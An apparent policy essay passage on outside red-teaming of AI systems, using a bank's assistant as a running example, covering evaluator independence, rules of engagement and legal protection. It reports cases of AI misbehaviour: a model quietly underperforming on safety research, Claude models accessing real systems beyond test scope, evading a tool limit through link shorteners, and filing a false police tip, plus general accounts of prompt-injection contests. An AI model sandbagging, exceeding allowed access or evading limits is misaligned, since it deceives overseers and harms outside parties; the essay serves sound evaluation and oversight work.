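Employees can also get flaws fixed more easily. A tester who sees the search function open the wrong folder can show the responsible engineer that afternoon and try again the next morning. She will still be there to test again when someone rewrites the system prompt the next month.

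The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, holds that outsiders can complement internal teams but can't replace them. It says outsiders can confirm the company's own tests by rerunning them or checking the reasoning, examine the same safety claims with methods they choose, or supply expertise and labor that the company lacks. The Forum warns that few organizations can do this work well, and that few people know both how to test a model and a field such as biology.

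The shortage the Forum describes is real, even though the Forum represents companies that outsiders would be testing. Its list also shows that a "third-party assessment" may give readers no check on the company, since an outsider who supplies missing expertise is in effect a temporary employee. The Forum even allows internal staff to do the checking if they are sufficiently independent of the teams they check.

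The US Navy's submarine red team combines inside knowledge with a separate reporting line, and the bank could do the same by having its in-house testers report to the head of internal audit. But employees usually can't publish what they find.

### What outsiders can say

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI companies should accept flaw reports from outsiders, as software companies have long done. The users of a general-purpose model are far more varied than any company's testers. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, makes a similar case and adds that outsiders are independent of the company's interests and need legal protection.

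An employee who finds that the assistant sometimes summarizes a stranger's statement can tell her manager, but if the manager launches anyway, the matter usually ends there. If an outside tester has the right to publish, the manager also has to weigh the chance that the finding will become public, even if the tester never publishes.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with the AI company Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from certain models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Someone inside Anthropic may have thought the same, but the public would probably not have heard about it.

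A second document published on the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of such access. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative so that confidential information wouldn't help other AI developers. METR could say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and how much of the reasoning they have to take on trust. Readers rarely learn that much from an in-house report, but outsiders still can't check the conclusion themselves.

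### Six kinds of dependence

People often describe testers as either independent or not. It is more useful to ask about six things separately:

- ownership: whether the bank, or anyone with a stake in it, controls the testing firm;
- payment: who pays, and whether the amount depends on the result;
- selection: who picked this firm, and whether they could have picked a gentler one;
- future access: whether a harsh report would cost the firm its next contract or its next look at the system;
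- editorial control: who can change or cut the report before others read it;
- reporting line: who hears the findings first, and whether that person can delay the launch.

A test can be independent in one way and not in another. METR (2026) was unpaid when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary, though METR signed off on the final text. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days of access and ran a small number of its own tests. A firm that charges its client full price but controls its own text could easily be more independent than METR was here.

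The reporting line gets the least attention. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence a company's decisions. For example, the bank could hire an independent firm but send its report to someone with no authority over the refund tool.

### A standard for outside evaluators

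The most detailed attempt to set rules for AI evaluators comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organizations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded the network and chairs it. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist for each evaluation. Under its terms:

- the company that provides the system must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator;
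- the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it;
- the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation, including whether anyone working on it also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

The heads of several AI companies called for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum then published an open letter in September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which sets five conditions. It appeared with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

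First, evaluators should be independent. No frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control. Second, companies should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Third, evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact the published evidence, but only for a limited time and to protect certain interests, such as security and customers' privacy. Fourth, evaluators need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues even if their report is unflattering. Fifth, they should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

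The conditions touch on all six kinds of dependence except selection. The companies would still choose who evaluates them.

#### An awkward case

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that Accenture, the consulting firm, would become one of its embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. Accenture already had a large partnership with Anthropic to help corporate clients adopt Anthropic's models, which seems hard to reconcile with the letter's rule against other significant business.

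Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) instead says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, so it could pass this test while failing the Forum's. A small nonprofit with no other business with Anthropic might still depend heavily on being invited back. Both rules are reasonable, and an evaluator should probably have to meet both.

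### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions whether the Forum's members are independent at all. He traces a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organization, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then worked for one of these charities. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that judged oil companies. His test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment less after learning about the ties. He doesn't claim to show that anyone softened a finding.

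Some of the best evidence for his argument comes from the evaluators themselves. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from the companies and had done no paid evaluations. The disclosure is unusually frank, but the policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for the company when they gave the money. A donation from a founder who had left a month earlier with a large shareholding wouldn't be included in either figure.

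People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and wrote a second post. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, says the standard has gaps that ordinary conflict-of-interest policies closed long ago:

- **Recent and future jobs.** The checklist asks whether evaluators *simultaneously* work for the company. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. One person on METR's October assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No".
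- **Competitors.** A rival's stake in an evaluator must be disclosed, but nothing expressly bars the rival from controlling it. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026, had taken investment from Anthropic the year before. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over it.
- **Future access.** An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and the standard can't address this.

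One more question on the form would easily close the first gap. Bak-Coleman learned about the job talks from METR's own disclosures, but the standard didn't ensure that readers could find out about them. Funding from competitors is a subtler problem because a rival's money might make an evaluator too harsh, and an overly harsh report also misleads people.

Future access is harder to deal with, since disclosure doesn't stop an evaluator from wanting to keep its access. The letter's call for protection from retaliation partly addresses this, though its signatories concede that their list isn't comprehensive and that far more work is necessary. But as long as companies choose their evaluators, a company can drop a harsh one without appearing to retaliate, simply by choosing someone else.

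### Who should choose the testers

In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, AI companies pledged to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different tests, and one might hire the firm that had designed its safeguards. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but her objection seems fair.

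The European Union's AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office discussed a draft with experts from 19 organizations in July 2026. Evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. If the office publishes the parts of each score as well as the total, the score could show that a firm does well on ownership but poorly on funding, which a simple yes or no would not.

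A more radical proposal would take the choice of auditor away from the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit.

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator? | What it does about independence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
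| White House accord | The company | Calls for it without defining it | Pledge by companies |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | The company | Sets minimum conditions | Open letter |
| EU AI Office | The company, with official scores for evaluators | Scores financial and management independence, among other things | Draft under discussion |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Separates auditors from the companies that pay | Proposal to the US government |

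Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a middle course in which frontier companies would pay into a common fund, so no single company could cut off an evaluator it disliked. But the Frontier Model Forum would launch the fund, so the industry as a whole would still have some control over the money.

All four proposals in the table target companies that build models, so none would help the bank's customers directly. Bank supervisors have gone further in one respect, since DORA requires significant banks to use outside firms for threat-led tests.

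Independence also can't make up for a badly chosen question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### A randomized trial of auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution regulation, not AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire a private firm to audit their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

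The trial covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to take fresh readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more the closer their readings were to the second team's.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but according to the fresh readings, 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

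This result is relevant because a company creates the same conflict of interest when it hires its own red team. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much random assignment would achieve without the second team's checks. The Gujarat audits were also compulsory, whereas companies would choose whether to pay into the proposed clearinghouse, and those with the most to hide could stay out.

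Red teaming is also harder to check than pollution testing. A pollution reading follows a set procedure, so a second team can show that the first team lied. A red team can please a client without lying, by ending its search early. Repeating its tests would reveal a false result but not an attack it never tried. Random assignment may also be a bigger problem in red teaming than in Gujarat, since a firm that is excellent at web security may know little about how models fail.

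The trial's findings therefore apply best to tests with a fixed procedure. If the bank wants outsiders to believe that a refund trick now works on 12% of messages instead of 30%, someone other than the bank should pick the firm that reruns the 200 messages. An open-ended search requires particular skills, so the bank can't choose a firm at random. It can still let its audit committee choose the firm, agree on a fixed fee in advance, and occasionally hire a second firm to attack the same part of the assistant without seeing the first report.

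### What different testers find

An independent team can still be the wrong team. Each kind of tester tends to notice different failures.

Security specialists are good at tracing a weakness through ordinary software, but they would be less sure how to judge a polite reply that tells someone in debt to stop paying rent. Positive Security's testers did the first kind of work at a business bank.

Testing for risks in specialized fields takes a domain expert. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a chemist may know other ways of writing a compound's name that get past a safeguard. Experts are also better placed to judge whether a dangerous answer is correct. But they are expensive, and many have never attacked a computer system, so they often need to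 work with someone who has.

#### Crowds

A crowd of testers is useful for variety. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, but roughly 50 people produced about 80% of them. Anyone who hires a crowd for its diversity should therefore report how many people produced most of the attacks.

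The DEF CON contest of 2023 had 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. Participants averaged about eight conversations each, enough to try many ideas but not to pursue one for long. The contest also tested only models, not whole applications.

Later contests came closer to the bank's situation. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft contest in which participants tried to make a simulated email assistant follow instructions hidden in emails they sent it. The 839 participants produced 208,095 different attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger contest run by the security company Gray Swan, with 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 led an agent to break its rules, for example by disclosing data or making a forbidden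 payment.

That is a success rate of around 3%, but it is a poor measure of any one agent's safety because contestants repeat what works and share tips. The more useful finding is that most agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

Crowd testing also requires a safe copy of the system. The bank can't invite 800 strangers to attack an application that holds real account records, so contestants would have to work on a replica with invented customers.

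#### People and automated tools

Automated tools can send a thousand messages overnight, so they are well suited to repeated measurement. It is less clear whether they find more flaws than people do.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examined 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security puzzles. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although people who solved a puzzle by hand were often faster. Only 5.2% of the users automated their attacks. They were probably already more skilled than the rest, so their skill may explain as much of the gap as their tools do. The researchers' company, Dreadnode, sells automated testing.

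*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Automated attacks beat most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, and about 500 people competing for prizes beat every defense they faced. Models have improved a great deal since both studies, so neither shows how today's AI agents would compare with a good human team. For now it makes sense for the bank to use both human testers and AI agents, and to record which found each flaw.

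### Harm to the testers

Someone who tests how the assistant treats desperate customers may spend the day pretending to be one. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) argues that this differs from reviewing disturbing material someone else produced, because red teamers have to think like an abuser or a person in crisis, write the messages themselves, and keep pushing until the model produces something awful. The paper compares them with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and suggests borrowing the ways those professions protect their people. Actors, for instance, may have routines for leaving a role behind after a performance.

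The paper argues from comparable jobs and doesn't measure how often red teamers come to harm. Anthropic warned the crowdworkers in its 2022 study about the content and let them avoid topics they found too upsetting. Most of those who answered a well-being survey reported enjoying the work. That is mildly reassuring, but people who found the work distressing may have left before they could answer.

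A bank can protect its testers cheaply. It can tell them before they sign up what they are likely to read, let them refuse a topic without giving a reason or losing pay, limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material, and pay for counseling from someone who doesn't report to the testers' manager. It should also avoid giving all the racist abuse to testers from the groups it targets, though they may be best at recognizing it. Contractors and crowdworkers are the easiest to forget, but they need the same protection as employees.

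### When the tester is an AI model

Giving the most upsetting work to an AI model would spare human testers and cost less. But the model can miss flaws, which makes the system being tested look safer than it is.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Employees had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI called it safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

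OpenAI wasn't testing red teaming of applications, so the same thing may not happen there. Still, a model might have ethical doubts about attacking a bank's assistant. The bank can find another tester if the model openly refuses, but if the model quietly tries less hard, it will report that 500 attacks failed, and the bank may conclude that its defenses are good.

A person should therefore read a sample of the attacks as well as the verdicts. The bank can also give the AI tester, among its other work, an old version of the assistant with a flaw that human testers have already found. If the AI tester misses that flaw, then its finding no flaws in the new version is very weak evidence that there are none.

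## What testers may do: rules of engagement and legal protection

The bank has to write down what testers may do before they attack its assistant. Without written permission, a tester looks much like a thief to the bank's fraud desk, to the model's supplier and possibly to a court. The rules also affect what the results mean, because 500 failed attacks are weak evidence of safety if the rules forbid the attack most likely to work.

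### What a European test plan contains

The most thorough model a bank can follow is the plan that testers write before a threat-led test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the plan to describe, for each scenario, the attacker the testers will imitate, what that attacker wants, the systems the testers will target and the flags they hope to reach. The plan must also set out each expected route, with a timetable for getting in, moving through the bank's systems and getting out.

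The plan must list both permitted and forbidden techniques. It must also set ethical limits on social engineering, which means tricking people instead of machines, and explain how the testers will protect the privacy of anyone involved. For example, a bank might let a tester pose as a colleague when phoning an employee, but not invent a family emergency. If the testers want to enter a building, the ECB expects safeguards such as the bank's formal consent.

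The red team has a manager, who is the single point of contact, and a deputy, but the plan gives contact details for every tester. Everyone uses encrypted channels and a code name for the bank, and keeps the messages as evidence of who approved what. As far as possible, the testers tell the control team in advance which web domains, email addresses and files they will use, so that if anything else unfamiliar appears in the bank's systems that week, the control team knows it may come from a real intruder.

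The head of the control team may suspend the test after consulting the test manager, for example if the test threatens to damage data or disrupt a service. If the testers find a critical flaw, the bank can start repairing it before the test ends.

The testers log everything they do. Afterwards they remove their back doors and other malware, and the compromised passwords and keys have to be deleted or changed. Backups made during the test may contain the testers' tools, so someone has to plan for those too. The ECB would prefer the cleanup to wait until testers and defenders have replayed the attack together. Waiting helps the defenders trace what happened, but it could leave a back door in a live system for weeks. The ECB also recommends a switch that disables the testers' tools on a set date, which seems essential if the cleanup is delayed.

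Testers may improvise, but the control team and the test manager must approve changes to the plan. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the final report to state any deviations from the plan and any leg-ups the testers received.

#### Leg-ups

A leg-up is help for testers who are stuck, such as a password, a connection to the internal network or information about a target. They can ask for one if they are short of time, don't know enough about the business or can't get past the bank's defenses. The control team and the test manager must both agree, and there should be no other reasonable way forward. The plan specifies each likely leg-up, who will grant it, how and by what date.

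This is justified because testers have less time than criminals and must obey the law. The bank may brief its testers at the start for the same reason. In the ECB's experience, banks learn more from a test when they share more relevant information, provided a skilled attacker with more time could have obtained it.

Suppose the testers spend two weeks failing to get a doctored invoice past the bank's upload scanner. The bank then gives them a leg-up by putting the invoice into a dummy customer's documents, and the assistant pays the fraudster's refund. The bank has learned that the scanner blocked the testers for two weeks and that no later control would have stopped the payment. Without the leg-up, it would have learned only about the scanner. If nobody logged the leg-up, a reader would wrongly conclude that an outsider had carried out the whole attack.

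### Draft rules for the bank's assistant

The bank's test is smaller than a threat-led test, so its rules can fit on a page or two. The figures below are illustrative.

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Testers use 20 accounts with invented customers and documents. They may not open or ask about any other account. The accounts close automatically on the last day. |
| Money | In the live app, refunds may total no more than $400 and go only to accounts the bank owns. |
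| Allowed techniques | False claims in the chat, instructions planted in dummy customers' documents, and requests that swap one dummy account number for another. |
| Forbidden techniques | Deceiving real customers, threatening employees, or sending enough traffic to slow the service. |
| Real customer data | A tester who sees any stops that attack, notes where it appeared without copying it, and phones the bank within an hour. |
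| Third-party services | Testers leave payment processors, merchants and software suppliers alone unless the supplier has agreed in writing. |
| Model supplier | The bank obtains the supplier's written consent to the attacks and gives testers a separate access key, so that a suspension doesn't shut down the real assistant. |
| Contacts | One person at the bank and a deputy, both reachable at night, can stop the test. |
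| Leg-ups | After three days without progress, the bank may plant a document or reveal the system prompt. It logs the time and the reason. |
| Log | Every attempt, including failures, with the time, account, software version and result. |
| Stop condition | Everyone stops if money reaches an outside account, a real customer's record appears twice, or anyone suspects a real attack. |
| Cleanup | Testers remove planted documents, the bank changes exposed passwords, and both delete sensitive data after the final report. |

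The model supplier is the party a bank is most likely to forget. The supplier may be unable to tell a jailbreak test from a customer's real attempt to misuse the model.

The spending limit also affects what the bank can measure. In the earlier refund test, the testers sent 200 messages five times each. If every attempt produced a $20 refund, the test would cost $20,000, and a $400 limit could end it after 20 successes. The testers should therefore measure the success rate on a copy whose refund tool records payments without making them, then use a few live refunds to confirm that the real tool behaves the same way.

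### Settings that change the result

If the bank tests a copy, it has to check how the copy differs from the live app. The copy may, for instance, lack the fraud alarm or have looser permissions. Every important attack that succeeds on the copy should get at least one careful trial on the real system.

As in a threat-led test, the bank should not tell the fraud desk about the exercise if it wants to know whether anyone would notice an attack. It could still warn the model's supplier, but it would then learn nothing about the supplier's own monitoring.

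The bank needs tests with the filters off, to learn what the model would do if an attack got through, and with them on, to learn what a customer or thief would experience. It can't simply multiply the results. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of malicious documents, and the model, tested alone, obeys 30% of them. Multiplying the 10% that get through by 30% gives an overall success rate of 3%. But the documents that get past the filter may be the ones that look most like ordinary bank records, and the model may obey 60% of those. The true rate would then be 6%, and an attacker who learned which documents got through would succeed even more often.

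A limit on queries can also hide a weakness. The refund test takes 2,000 conversations, including the matching messages that leave out the false claim. If the app allows each account 50 conversations a day, a tester with one account needs 40 days, and testers with 20 accounts need two. The limit is a real defense because a thief with one account faces it too. But the bank should test the limit separately and lift it when measuring how the model behaves, or it will mistake a slow attack for one that doesn't work.

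### What each level of access supports

Outside testers often receive too little access to draw firm conclusions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and time, which companies tend to bundle together, and proposes three levels of access. The paper is about testing models for dangerous capabilities, so the last column applies its scheme to the bank.

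| Level | What the tester gets | What a tester could conclude about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access (send messages, read replies) and minimal information | Which of the attacks they tried worked. When an attack fails, they can't say what stopped it. |
| AL2 | Grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internal workings) and substantial information | Which safeguard stopped an attack, and how close the attack came to working. |
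| AL3 | White-box access (a full view, with the ability to retrain the model) and comprehensive information | Whether the model can do something it normally refuses to do, even under the strongest known attacks. |

Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word, are one kind of grey-box access. A black-box tester who sees the assistant decline an undeserved refund ten times in a row might record a safe result. But if the log-probabilities show a 4% chance of starting a refund request each time, ten refusals in a row are quite likely (about 66%), and someone who keeps trying will eventually get the refund.

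Charnock and colleagues also point out that seeing a model's written reasoning helps testers tell whether it refused a task or couldn't do it. Testers who can use only the released product are limited by its safeguards, which can hide the model's capabilities, and by rate limits, which may keep them from running enough trials. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days to test a model before its release, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

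Access also creates risks. An evaluator who works for several companies could carry secrets from one to another, and someone with a version of the model that never refuses could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with ordinary precautions such as temporary accounts, access logs and confidentiality agreements. That is plausible, since auditors in other industries already work this way, but companies would need staff to administer the precautions.

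The levels don't fit the bank's case well. The bank probably can't offer white-box access because the supplier holds the model, but it can offer the system prompt, the search permissions, the refund tool's code and the logs, and these matter more here. A tester who can read the tool's code can see that it never checks the recipient's account, which access to the model would not reveal. The bank's report should therefore describe access to the model and to the rest of the application separately.

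### Testers nobody invited

Someone who tests the assistant uninvited has none of this paperwork. In the United States, their main legal risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorized access that allows both criminal charges and lawsuits. A customer who talks the assistant into writing a limerick is unlikely to violate it, but one who changes an account number to see whether a stranger's statement opens might well do so, even if they report the flaw an hour later.

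In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy was an improvement, but it doesn't stop a company from suing. Because it covers security flaws, it's unclear how much it helps someone testing whether an assistant gives worse advice to immigrants.

Most uninvited testers are more likely to lose their account than to end up in court. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, forbid users from bypassing its safety measures, which is what a jailbreak tester tries to do. A company can enforce such a rule in minutes, cutting off the tester's access to the system they were studying.

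*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the company's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbor, is not to suspend their accounts for the research. Because a company might approve only friendly researchers, the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, or that companies give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

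A criminal could claim to be a researcher, which is a bigger problem for the technical promise than for the legal one. A court can examine afterwards what someone did with a flaw, but a company that sees a user extracting instructions for a weapon has to decide immediately how to respond. Vetting researchers in advance helps, but it leaves out customers who find a flaw by accident.

#### What bounties cover

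Many companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and the rules of these bug bounties often include some legal protection. But the programs grew out of security work, and their coverage of safety flaws varies. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks when it opened its bounty in 2023. Google's program for AI products, announced in October 2025, pays for attacks that steal data or make a product take unauthorized actions, but not for jailbreaks that only change what a model writes. Anthropic, by contrast, offered selected researchers up to $15,000 in 2024 for a jailbreak that worked across many forbidden subjects. Companies often revise their rules, so testers should keep a dated copy of the version they relied on.

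The bank could publish a safe harbor of its own. It might let customers probe the assistant from their own accounts, tell them to stop at the first sign of someone else's data, and promise not to sue anyone who follows these rules. But the bank can only make promises about its own systems. A customer who jailbreaks the assistant is also attacking the supplier's model, so the bank should ask the supplier to make the same promise.

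### Cathedral and Anthropic

Testing can go badly wrong even when a bounty exists, as a dispute in October 2026 shows. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools to government agencies and companies. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into sensitive Anthropic systems. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

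Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also said they had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

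Anthropic and Cathedral also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug bounty, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on *The Washington Post*. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules, not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

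Alex Stamos, the head of security at another AI company, read Cathedral's draft at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His opinion is good support for the finding, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules, because testers can break the rules and still find a real flaw.

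The case is mainly a test of the rule on third-party services. A supplier's software was apparently easier to break into than Anthropic's own. Forbidding bounty testers to touch such software leaves that route untested, but allowing it may invite them into systems the company has no right to open to them. The best answer is probably to get consent from the most important suppliers in advance. Failing that, the company can use its rules to have testers report the suspected route, then test it together with the supplier.

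Two people can easily disagree about what an "absolute minimum" of salary data is, so a rule that testers stop at the first real record and phone the company is much easier to apply. A complete log would show what Cathedral opened. It would also explain the two accounts of how long the attack took, "less than 12 hours" and "several days", which can both be accurate if one leaves out the failed attempts.

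### When the tester is a model

Rules need even more care when the tester is itself an AI model, because a model may run the same test thousands of times and treat a gap in its instructions as permission. Anthropic reported several such failures in 2026.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests built by one outside partner. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real.

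The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, while testing Claude Mythos 5 with the model's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. There are good reasons to switch off safeguards when measuring what a model can do, and some tests need the internet. A test that combines the two needs a person or an automated system that can stop a run while it is happening.

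Anthropic now asks outside organizations to follow stricter rules when they test its unreleased models without these safeguards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). By default, the test environment has no internet connection, and testers check this before every evaluation. They first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision. They also make sure the task is possible, because a model that can't finish a task often tries another way. A monitor that has been given the scope ends any run that goes outside it.

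The bank could adopt one of these rules at no cost. Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If that claim turns out to be false, the model has no instruction to stay offline. The bank should tell its AI tester not to open any account outside the list of 20, whatever it finds, and give the tester a password that opens only those 20.

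#### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) extended the search to less serious cases. Claude had used basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted a sensitive form, got around tokens or fees that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world effect minimal and said it had briefed the White House and told each agency involved.

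A Korean summary of the report, 박정환's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that in most cases the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic thought clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures, but it also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate.

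The form was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it falsely wrote that it might have information about a case. Its instructions were never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms.

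Any list of forbidden actions has this weakness, because its author has to foresee every mistake. A list of permitted actions is safer when the tester can reach outsiders. If the instructions had allowed Claude only to read pages and fill in practice forms, they would have ruled out the tip even if nobody had thought of murder cases. But a model with a short list of permitted actions will miss some attacks, so the bank should use such a list on the live app and give its AI tester more freedom on an isolated copy.

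The police marked the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives, so Anthropic can fairly argue that it did little harm. The police objected more to the delay. Claude sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police heard about it on October 7, 81 days after it was sent. A rule requiring prompt notice would have shortened the delay by nine days at most, because Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72. To avoid those 72 days, someone would have had to check the log while the model was still working.

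## What to report, to whom and when

The Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip 81 days late, and a red team's findings can reach people just as late if nobody has decided who should receive them. If testers find that a bank's AI assistant pays undeserved refunds, the bank needs the full findings, including the exact messages that worked. The model's supplier and other companies using the model need enough detail to check for the same flaw. Customers need to know whether their money is safe, but the bank shouldn't publish the messages that worked, because anyone could then send them.

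These three documents are easy to confuse. When a company says its red-team findings are too dangerous to publish, that may be true only of the attack text.

| Document | Who gets it | What it must contain | What it may leave out | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | The bank, and its supervisor on request | Methods, results, attack text and logs | Personal data the testers came across | Critical flaws at once, the rest soon after the test |
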